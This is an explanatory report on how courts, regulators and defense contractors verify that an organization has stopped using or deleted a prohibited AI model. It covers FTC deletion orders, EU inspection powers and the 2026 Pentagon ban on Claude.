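# Verifying that an organization has stopped using a prohibited AI capability

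## What does an order to stop using an AI capability cover?

An order to stop using an AI capability is a court's or regulator's demand that a company give up an AI system or something the system can do. Depending on the wording, the company may have to stop running a model, destroy it, keep it from producing certain material, or abandon the method behind it. Verifying that the company has obeyed is hard, partly because a model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy, alter, or use to make another model.

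### Models and their copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a number called a weight. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. After training, the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. Developers state a model's size in parameters, a slightly broader term that includes the weights.

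Anyone who has a model's weights has the capability for most purposes, because they can reproduce most of what the model does without paying to train it. *The Deletion Remedy*, a law review article by Wilf-Townsend (2025), calls the weights the primary asset that a developer gets for its training money, and cites estimated training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Destroying the training data achieves little on its own, since the trained model works just as well without it. *AI Model Disgorgement*, by Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), also concludes, on engineering grounds, that to "just delete the data" is not a workable fix, because a large model's parameters hold so many statistical correlations that nobody can easily tell what effect one piece of data had.

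A model seldom exists as a single file. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists several types of weights, including those from intermediate checkpoints (snapshots that developers save during training) and those of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights through further training, usually to suit the model to a particular task. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which transfers ability without copying any weights. A derivative model is any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning, by distillation, or by merging or compressing existing weights.

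Many firms never hold the weights of the models they use. They send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) to a supplier, which runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. Such a firm can stop using a model by closing its account, and it has no file to delete. A firm that downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, has files to delete but no account to close.

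### Injunctions, contempt and specific wording

An injunction is a court order that requires or forbids particular conduct. The law review article *Interpreting Injunctions* says that parties who disobey one "face the prospect of contempt". Contempt is a finding that they defied the court, and it can lead to fines and other sanctions. A consent order has similar force, but its terms come from a settlement between the company and the agency, and the company can face penalties for breaking them. Either kind of order can provide for a monitor, an outside person or body that watches compliance over time.

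In US federal courts, an injunction must meet the requirements of Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. According to *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, the court must state the terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts "in reasonable detail", without referring to another document for the description. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that an order telling a university to "preserve" its women's bowling, golf and beach volleyball teams did not meet these requirements. An example closer to AI comes from JD Supra's *Exactly Which Trade Secrets*, which says a court cannot simply forbid a company to use "the trade secrets described in the plaintiff's complaint". An order against "the model at issue and related technology" would presumably fail under Rule 65 too.

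### Four kinds of order

Orders about AI fall into roughly four kinds, and a firm can obey one of them while doing exactly what another forbids.

A *use ban* forbids a firm from running a named model. The firm breaches the ban if it runs the model after the deadline, whether on its own machines or through a supplier's API, but not if it merely keeps the file. The ban's weak point is that it identifies the model by name. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the two were one model. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers (filtering programs) that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available to a small group of users. An order that named only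 one of them would have left the same capability running under the other name.

A *model deletion order* requires a firm to destroy a model and usually anything derived from it. Keeping the model breaches the order, even if nobody runs it again. The order's scope depends on how it defines what came from the prohibited material. The US Federal Trade Commission, which pioneered the remedy in 2019, has used the words "originated, in whole or in part" to cover products of unlawfully obtained data. Wilf-Townsend calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because a model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. He objects that this can be disproportionate. Broader wording also gives an inspector more files to trace back to their source.

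An *output ban* forbids a firm to produce a certain kind of material, such as images of a particular person. A single forbidden output breaches the ban, whichever model produced it. A firm can therefore comply while keeping all its model weights, provided that a filter catches requests for the material. The June 2026 episode ended in a similar way. Anthropic kept the underlying model but trained a classifier that blocked the known method of getting around its safeguards, and access was back worldwide by July 1.

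A *technique ban* forbids a method, such as a way of training or a patented process. Any use of the method breaches the ban, even in a product that shares no files with the old one. This is probably the hardest of the four to police, because someone must first decide whether a redesigned product still uses the forbidden method.

A dispute over television recorders shows that the kind of order affects how hard it is to verify compliance. After TiVo won a patent case against EchoStar, the court ordered EchoStar to stop infringing the patent and to disable the recording function in the receivers that infringed. EchoStar instead loaded redesigned software onto some of those receivers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases*, the trial court found EchoStar in contempt on both counts. It held that the new software was not "colorably different"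 from the old (that is, the differences were superficial), and that EchoStar had left recording switched on in receivers where the order required it off. IP-Watch's *TiVo Case More Closely Aligns US With Europe* (2011) reports that the full appeals court upheld $90 million in sanctions for failing to disable the receivers, but threw out a further $110 million for infringement and sent back the question of whether the redesign infringed. Inspecting the receivers was enough to establish whether EchoStar had disabled them, but deciding whether it had stopped using the patented technique required more litigation.

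### The letter and the spirit

American courts disagree about whether a firm is in contempt if it follows the wording of an order but defeats its purpose. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, an injunction barred Apple from prohibiting app developers from linking to outside ways to pay. Apple dropped the prohibition but, according to the think tank AEI, began charging a commission of 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through the links. The trial judge held Apple in contempt for violating the injunction's "spirit", and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) that the contempt was proven. According to AEI, most other appeals courts limit contempt to breaches of an order's clear and unambiguous text.

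In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court took *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) to decide whether a court may find a party in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction that does not mention the conduct. Apple argues that fair notice bars sanctions for something that no order forbade. The Court has held, in a bankruptcy case summarized in Temple Law School's *SCOTUS Adopts “No Fair Ground of Doubt” Standard*, that civil contempt is available where there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. Epic also relies on that phrase. In its Supreme Court brief, described in Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, Epic argues that Apple plainly set out to circumvent the injunction, and that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole".

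Orders against AI models are unusually easy to evade, because a few days of fine-tuning can turn a prohibited model into one with different weights and a new name. If courts decide that an order covers only what its text names, drafters will have to name each kind of derivative model in advance. If courts continue to read orders more broadly, drafters can be less exhaustive, but an inspector may not know which models to look for until a judge has ruled.

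### An invented firm

A made-up case helps to keep these distinctions straight. Calder is a software company that trained its own model with 70 billion parameters and built a product on it. A court orders Calder to stop using the model. On the day of the order, the capability exists in five places:

- the original file of weights, on Calder's servers;
- a fine-tuned version, which Calder adapted for customer support;
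- a much smaller model, which Calder distilled from the original;
- a backup of the original at a cloud supplier, which rents out storage and computing over the internet;
- the staff, who know how they built it.

The kind of order determines which of these it covers. The table gives the most natural reading of each kind, though a lawyer could contest several cells.

| Where the capability survives | Use ban | Model deletion order | Output ban | Technique ban |
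|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Breach to run it | Breach to keep it | Breach if it produces the forbidden output | Breach if running it uses the technique; unclear if only its training did |
| Fine-tuned version | Disputable unless the order names it | Breach to keep it, if the order covers derivatives | Same as for the original | Same as for the original |
| Distilled model | Probably no breach | Breach to keep it, if "made from" includes training on outputs | Same as for the original | Breach if distilling or running it uses the technique |
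| Cloud backup | No breach until someone runs it | Breach to leave it there | No breach until someone runs it | No breach until someone runs it |
| Staff know-how | No breach | No breach, perhaps even if they rebuild from scratch | No breach until a product gives the output | Breach when they apply the technique |

The court's order to "stop using the model" is a use ban, the narrowest reading in the table, so Calder could switch its customers to the distilled model the next morning and argue that it had complied.

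The cloud backup also raises the question of who has to obey the order. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents and employees, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, but only if they have actual notice of it. A storage supplier that doesn't know about the order has no duty under it, and its automatic backups may keep the file after Calder deletes its own copy. Perez makes the general point that when control of an AI system is spread among many actors, stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The order also binds Calder's staff while they work there, but probably not an engineer who leaves and rebuilds the model for someone unconnected to Calder, without Calder's help.

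### Acts and absences

Suppose the court goes further and orders Calder to delete the model and everything made from it. Calder sends back a log showing that an administrator erased the original file on a Tuesday afternoon. If the log is genuine, it is enough to establish that erasure, which was a single event on one machine. Under Rule 70, if a party fails to perform a specific act on time, a judge can have someone else perform it at that party's expense, so a court could in principle send a technician to erase the file. That remedy doesn't work for an order to stop using the model, because no one else can comply with it on Calder's behalf.

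The court, however, wants to know that no copy remains anywhere. Proving this would require a complete list of the places where a copy could be stored and a reliable search of each one. Even a thousand disks without a copy would only make the claim more likely, since one copy on a forgotten disk would disprove it. Copies are also easy to hide. Weights commonly take up two bytes each, so Calder's model is about 140 gigabytes, and a pocket-sized portable drive can hold several copies.

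Suppose an inspector searches a share *c* of the possible hiding places and has a chance *d* of recognizing a copy when looking straight at it. If one copy is equally likely to be in any of the places, the chance of overlooking it is 1 − *c* × *d*. With *c* at 90 percent and *d* at 95 percent, that is 14.5 percent, or about one in seven. This figure applies to a copy that someone forgot. A firm that is hiding a copy on purpose will put it in the tenth of places that the inspector doesn't search, and then the chance of overlooking it is close to 100 percent, however good the inspector's tools are. Nobody outside the firm knows *c*, because the list of places to search comes largely from the firm.

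A well-documented act can sometimes establish an absence. Achille and colleagues distinguish deterministic removal, where one can say that certain data categorically never affected a model, from probabilistic removal, where the data's remaining effect is close to zero. Retraining a model from scratch without the data is deterministic, while unlearning methods, which alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, are probabilistic. Confidence in retraining comes from knowing how someone built the model, and confidence in unlearning comes from measuring what the model does afterwards. However, even a perfect record of the retraining covers only the new model and is no evidence of what happened to the old one.

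Nobody can prove the absence outright, so any practical test of compliance will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm occurs when the test flags a firm that complied. For example, an inspector might mistake an unrelated model of the same size and design for Calder's, or conclude from similar answers that a new product descends from the old one when both learned from the same public text. A miss occurs when the test passes a firm that did not comply, for example because the inspector never heard of the cloud backup. For a given test, requiring stronger evidence of a violation produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

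Which error is worse depends on its consequences. A false alarm that leads to the destruction of a lawful model could cost its owner tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a miss leaves the prohibited capability in use. Contempt law puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. The Ninth Circuit panel in the Apple case required whoever alleges a breach to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the ordinary one in civil suits. If the evidence about Calder's backup is merely suggestive, Calder wins. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether to punish a company, but it means that the lack of a contempt finding is weak evidence that the model is gone.

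## What proof of deletion have regulators and courts asked for?

Regulators that order a firm to delete a model have mostly accepted a signed statement as proof. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the longest record of ordering such deletions, and its best-documented orders require someone at the firm to swear that the model is gone. The agency keeps some power to check, but the orders don't require an outsider to inspect the firm's storage.

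### Everalbum's sworn statement

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading them about this, and they settled in 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days to destroy the face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a picture of a face) of users who had not agreed to their creation, along with any "Affected Work Product", which the order defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.

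For each of the three, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the destruction. The order provides the wording of the oath and requires the signer's name, title and signature. It does not require a list of the destroyed models, a description of how the company searched for copies, deletion logs, or a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it would let an inspector recognize an exact copy that turned up later.

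The definition would cover a fine-tuned version of a model trained on Ever's photos, but it is less clear whether it would cover a distilled version. Applying the definition in either case requires knowing which data went into which model, and usually only the firm has a record of that.

The order also lets Everalbum keep material that another law or a court requires it to preserve, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. Everalbum must describe in detail what it kept and which legal duty required it. Within 30 days after that duty ends, it must swear that it has destroyed the material. The FTC therefore learns more about the copies Everalbum kept than about the ones it destroyed. There is also a case for deliberately keeping one copy, because once the last copy is gone, nobody can compare a suspect product with the original. A neutral examiner could hold a sealed copy for that purpose. The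 order does not require this, though its exception for requests from a government agency might allow it.

Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, filed a sworn compliance report in May 2022. The public version includes more than thirty signed receipts from staff who had received a copy of the order. Its only sentence about the deletion itself says that the company submitted its statements on time. Elsewhere in the report, the company says that none of the technology it sells was trained on data from Ever, and that its training images come from public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers. That claim is potentially more useful than the bare statement of deletion, because purchase contracts and training records could support or contradict it. The public report includes no such documents, so outsiders can't use it to check either claim, though nothing in the report suggests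 that the company lied.

### What an oath adds

A sworn certification works best against lying. Under US federal law, people commit perjury when they willfully swear to something they do not believe. Suppose Calder, the invented software company, has 90 days to delete its model. The chief executive asks each department head to erase it, hears back that they have, and signs the certification. Nobody remembered the backup at the cloud supplier. The certification is false, but the chief executive believed it and so has not committed perjury. Calder has still breached the order and could face civil penalties, but only if someone finds the backup.

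Suppose, for illustration, that 100 firms are ordered to delete a model and swear under oath that they have done so. Eighty destroy every copy, fifteen overlook one, and five keep one on purpose. If the threat of perjury stops three of those five from signing, 97 firms sign, and 80 of them (82 percent) have complied. That is only slightly better than the 80 percent compliance rate without the oath. Now suppose that having to sign also leads ten of the fifteen careless firms to search properly and destroy the copy they find. Then 90 of the 97 signers, or 93 percent, have complied. Most of the benefit in this example comes from firms searching more carefully before they sign, so the agency has good reason to ask how they searched.

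The FTC has asked for that kind of detail, though not about models. In 2022 it settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over allegations that they had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without properly notifying parents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the companies had to describe how they notified parents and how many accounts received the notice, and confirm that they had destroyed the data of children whose parents did not consent. For models, they only had to submit a sworn statement that they had deleted or destroyed any affected work product. The settlement defined that term as Everalbum's did, with children's data in place of biometric data.

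### Models that nobody had identified

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the FTC never alleged in the WW case that the companies had trained an algorithm on the children's data, and nobody had identified any affected work product. A firm with no such model could have sent the FTC the same statement as a firm that had forgotten about one. To tell them apart, the agency would have needed an inventory of the firm's models and the data used to train each one.

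A later order also left the firm to vouch for whether deletion was feasible. In 2023 the FTC told Ring, which makes home security cameras, to destroy its affected work product "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" (quoted in Wilf-Townsend). Erasing a whole model file is hardly ever infeasible, so the exception presumably matters where a firm cannot trace what the forbidden recordings went into, or cannot separate the result from everything else. An outsider would have the most trouble judging whether the firm's excuse was valid in those same cases.

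Sometimes the firm that would have to prove deletion has largely shut down. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that received the FTC's first deletion order in 2019, was already defunct when the agency filed its complaint. A defunct company may have no one left who knows where its old files are.

### Rite Aid and its suppliers

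The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC accused it of failing to protect customers whom the system wrongly flagged. The resulting order, from February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must also destroy the photos and videos it collected for the system, together with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". HIPAA Journal and Perez both report a 45-day deadline for the photos and videos, and Perez adds that Rite Aid had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

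Rite Aid obtained the technology from two vendors, and Lee points out that the deletion clause may not cover the model that caused the harm. The wording would exclude a vendor's model that had learned from other people's faces. Rite Aid could truthfully swear that it had destroyed everything derived from its own photos while the vendor kept selling the same model to other shops. Proof that Rite Aid had complied with the clause would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful model was gone.

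The order also requires Rite Aid to tell third parties that received its images to delete them and anything developed from them. Lee finds it unclear what would happen if they refused, because they did not sign the settlement, though she suggests that a refusal might give the FTC grounds to act against them. Rite Aid can swear that it sent the instruction, but not that the third parties followed it. The instruction would still be useful in Calder's case, because the cloud supplier could not claim to be unaware of the order if it kept the backup.

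Rite Aid's record also gave reason to doubt its word. The company had been under an FTC data security order since 2010 and, according to the FTC, had violated it, in part by conducting many security assessments of its suppliers orally and keeping no supporting documents. Under the new settlement, independent assessors review the company's information security program, but for the order's provisions as a whole, the FTC receives an annual certification from the chief executive.

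### Alipay's scoring model

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model that scored how likely users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, were to have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay users' data without proper consent. It first sent data on about 16 million users, in three transfers between April and July 2018, so that Alipay could build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in all, which Alipay used to produce scores and update the model.

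Those updates make it less clear what counts as "the model." Alipay could have saved many slightly different versions as data came in over nearly five years. Apple had also received some of the scores, which someone could in principle use to train an imitation of the model. The PIPC announcement doesn't mention older versions or derivative models, give a deadline, or specify what evidence of destruction Alipay had to produce, although the order itself may be more specific.

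Kakao Pay lost a court challenge to its own penalty of about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) on June 11, 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the Seoul Administrative Court held that users had agreed to the use of their data for purposes like identification and billing, but not to its transfer to Alipay for scoring. The ruling strengthens the legal premise of the Alipay order by confirming that the data behind the model should never have left Kakao Pay. It is not evidence that the model is gone, because the case concerned Kakao Pay's penalty and not Alipay's compliance. Neither the PIPC's announcement nor Sung records any confirmation that Alipay carried out the order.

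### Pirated books and memorized lyrics

Copyright cases have raised the question of whether to delete the training data or the model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, and the judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, subject to any duty to preserve evidence, but does not require it to destroy a model.

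That makes the duty relatively easy to check. Library Genesis catalogs its books by hash, so an examiner with access to the company's storage could search for exact copies. But deleting the files leaves the trained model in place, and *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, objects to such remedies for that reason. It argues that a firm facing nothing worse may decide that getting caught costs less than buying a license. The objection is weaker in *Bartz*, where the judge had found the training lawful, but it would apply fully where the training itself was unlawful.

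GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Germany over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself a form of copying, since simple prompts could reproduce them. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models as well as in their answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

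The two parts of that order need different evidence. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for the lyrics and see whether they appear. If a filter blocks them, OpenAI has fixed the outputs, but the lyrics may still be in the weights, where on the court's reasoning they remain an unlawful copy. The absence of lyrics in the output therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI has complied with the whole order. GEMA could prove its original case by getting the model to reproduce the songs, but a later breach would be harder to prove if the lyrics were still in the weights and training or a filter kept them out of the output.

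### Inspection powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies less on a firm's own statement because it gives officials the right to inspect models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 93, it may require a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

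National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. They can see the documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have found other checks insufficient. Neither access provision mentions model weights by name. The phrase about further technical means seems broad enough to include them, though a provider might contest that.

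These powers do not amount to a deletion remedy. The Act defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall means getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Calder could do both and still keep the weights on its servers. European regulators thus have stronger inspection powers than the FTC orders provide, but the duty they enforce is easier to check, since customers would notice if a withdrawn model were still on sale.

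Other laws on stopping AI are even vaguer. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of the forty fully specified what a firm must preserve after a stop or when it may resume.

### Do the orders rest on the firm's word?

Perez argues that the FTC's deletion orders depend on the firm's own sworn certification. This is right about the proof that a firm must provide without being asked. Everalbum and WW each had to swear that they had deleted their affected models, and Rite Aid's order required the same kind of statement even though the company had a history of missing paperwork.

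The FTC order against Everalbum gives the agency powers that could be very useful to an investigator with a good lead. The agency can demand further sworn reports and inspect records on ten days' notice. Its staff may interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk, pose as customers or suppliers, and use the agency's ordinary legal powers to compel evidence. The company must keep all records needed to show full compliance, and the order lasts at least twenty years.

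Investigators would have difficulty getting the lead. A request for records helps if they know which records to ask for, but the order doesn't specify which ones would show that a model is gone. An investigator posing as a customer can try the firm's product but can't see what is on its servers. The most promising source is probably a current or former engineer, who may know about the old checkpoint on somebody's workstation, but the order allows interviews only with people who consent. When Paravision reported on this part of the order after a year, it wrote only that it "will comply". The report mentions no inspection, though one could have taken place without being made public.

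Perez develops a useful comparison with aviation. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the software changes and other corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". The planes stayed on the ground until there was evidence that the danger had been dealt with. By contrast, a firm under an FTC deletion order keeps trading, submits its statement by the deadline, and has to stop only if the agency discovers a problem. Regulators could borrow the aviation approach by barring a firm from releasing a replacement model until it had documented where the replacement came from. This would work for a product that needs permission to operate, but it would do little about a copy that the firm never meant to release.

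### A remedy in retreat

The FTC may not develop its standard of proof much further, because it has been moving away from deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the actual problem. On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that did not require them to delete data. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. The older orders remain in force, and Everalbum's successor will be bound until at least 2041, but with fewer new orders there will be fewer chances to learn what good evidence of deletion looks like.

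Private plaintiffs have asked courts to order deletion. The *New York Times*, for example, wants OpenAI to destroy every model that incorporates its articles. But as of 2025, Wilf-Townsend could find no US court that had ruled on this remedy, and so none that had said what a firm must show to prove deletion.

Wilf-Townsend argues that the remedy can be disproportionate, and would have courts weigh the firm's culpability, the hardship on each side and the availability of narrower remedies. This would be fairer in many cases, but it could make compliance harder to verify. The FTC's all-or-nothing wording is harsh, but fairly simple to apply. Good training records can show whether any of the prohibited data went into a model, and if it did, the whole file must be deleted. If a narrower remedy instead lets the firm keep running the model with part of its learning removed, an inspector has to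 find out whether any of that learning remains.

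## How do organizations prove they no longer use a banned supplier's model?

Sworn deletion statements only suit firms that have a copy of the model. A firm that uses the model through an API has to show instead that it no longer sends requests to the supplier and that none of its vendors do so on its behalf. In 2026, contractors across the US defense industry had to certify this about Claude, Anthropic's model, mainly by filling in forms.

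### The ban on Claude

Anthropic let the US military use Claude but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" of the model, and it refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The same day, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Officials later narrowed this ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defense contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

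On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers defense purchases that involve national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) can apply across the government, but in this case it covers only Pentagon contracts. The law firm Goodwin concluded that neither statute applies to a company's internal use of Claude or to commercial business unrelated to a government contract.

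Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. The government argued that a company that restricts how the military uses its model, and shapes the model's behavior in each new version, could cause it to fail during an operation. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, under laws meant for saboteurs. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely for Anthropic and found the section 3252 designation unlawful (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels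 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. As of December 2026, the FASCSA designation stands and contractors still have to comply with it.

In an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court majority approved of Hegseth's choice to make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the Pentagon's main contractors. But the ban still requires that inquiry, because it covers only work on Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon left it to the contractors to find out which uses of Claude are covered.

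### What a contractor has to do

A March 6 Pentagon memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance within 180 days of the memo (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Breaking Defense obtained a second memo, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its own contractors to report any use by August 1 and remove it by September 1.

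The most detailed account of the process is a law firm's client guide, Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (July 2026). The firm advises contractors to read their contracts first, because their duties depend on particular clauses, and some officials have demanded certifications under contracts that may not contain those clauses. The next step is to inventory their use of Anthropic's products, which Mayer Brown suggests dividing into direct use in performing the contract, use in business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial use.

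The FASCSA clauses generally require a "reasonable inquiry". Federal procurement rules define this as an inquiry designed to uncover information the contractor already has, and one that need not include an audit. A contractor can therefore meet the standard by checking its purchase records and asking its managers, without anyone examining its computers or network traffic.

The contractor also has to question its suppliers. Prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, have sent their subcontractors long questionnaires. A subcontractor may have to state whether anything it delivers runs on Anthropic's technology, whether its vendors use that technology, whether it plans to adopt it, and how quickly it could remove it. A contractor that discovers a use covered by the ban must report it within three business days and plan how to deal with it. Some prime contractors insist on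 a detailed removal plan with a fixed end date.

Many of the questionnaires end with a signed certification that invokes the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the federal government. An honest mistake is not a crime, but Mayer Brown warns that a careless or incomplete answer can still carry legal risk.

Honest mistakes add up quickly in a long supply chain. Suppose ten of a prime contractor's forty subcontractors use Claude in their deliverables, and each of the ten has a 90 percent chance of noticing and honestly reports any use it finds. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten report their use is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The prime contractor would therefore miss at least one use about two times in three.

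The March memo also allowed exemptions for critical national security work with no viable alternative. A Pentagon unit that wanted one had to submit a risk mitigation plan. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer whom Alper interviewed, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". These requests are useful evidence because a unit that asks to keep using Claude discloses that it uses it.

### How two honest firms can certify different things

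Mayer Brown found that agencies, and even offices within one agency, were sending forms with different deadlines, scopes and wording. Some prime contractors then wrote their own versions. The firm saw one checkbox form so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably tick either box.

Suppose two subcontractors, Dunmore and Pike, write scheduling software for the Air Force. Both use Claude to sort their invoices, including those for Air Force work, but not in the software or to write it. Dunmore gets a short form on which it must tick whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products in performing the contract. It takes "performing" to mean writing and delivering the software, so it ticks "does not". Pike's prime contractor has drafted a stricter form. Pike must either certify a verified absence of Anthropic's products, after a comprehensive audit of its internal systems and vendors,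 or disclose the use and attach a plan to remove it. Pike discloses its use. Only Pike is therefore recorded as a Claude user, although both companies use it in the same way.

A count of the "does not" boxes would therefore reflect the forms themselves as much as the use of Claude. Mayer Brown advises contractors to state which contracts and systems they checked, and to avoid certifying more than they have verified. This protects the signer and lets the official see how far the search went.

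After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law doesn't require this, but it would make compliance easier to prove. A firm that forbids Claude everywhere can block Anthropic's addresses on its network and treat any request to them as a violation. If it keeps Claude for its civilian customers, it has to show that nobody used it for defense work, which depends on what each employee was working on when they used it.

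### Where the use hides

The biggest gap is probably products that call the model in the background. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract to or partner with one another, so a customer may not realize that an application relies on Anthropic. If a contractor buys a help-desk tool whose vendor passes difficult questions to Claude, the contractor's network logs will show traffic to the vendor but none to Anthropic. Identifying the model from the tool's answers is a separate and harder problem. The vendor could also switch models later, which would make earlier information about the model it uses out of date.

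A subcontractor's engineers may internally use a coding assistant that lets them choose among models from several companies, in which case the purchase records name only the assistant. The California court noted that contractors supply the government with products "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees". Code that Claude wrote last year runs without contacting Anthropic, and it is unclear whether using that code counts as using Anthropic's products. Nobody can reliably tell from finished code whether a particular model wrote it. According to Turner, contractors may also struggle to ensure that their software contains no open-source code that came from Anthropic.

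Staff may also use the model through personal accounts. An engineer who pays for Claude personally and pastes part of a contract document into it on a home laptop leaves no invoice at the firm and no traffic on its network. The firm can ask its staff, but an engineer who has broken the rules has good reason not to admit it.

The Pentagon had similar trouble with its own systems. It had planned to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August, but in October the BBC reported that it had done so later than planned because several systems contained Claude, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Maven, which Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, had used Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon that "it's already been replaced", according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon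 has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar was in a good position to know, but he was vouching for a system that his own company runs.

### What Anthropic's own records could confirm

An obvious check would be to ask the model's supplier for its account records. A supplier that charges by usage has to record how many requests each account sent and when. If a contractor certified that it stopped on September 1 and its account sent requests on September 10, it would have to explain the discrepancy. But the forms that Mayer Brown describes are for contractors and their suppliers to fill out, and they do not call for account records from Anthropic.

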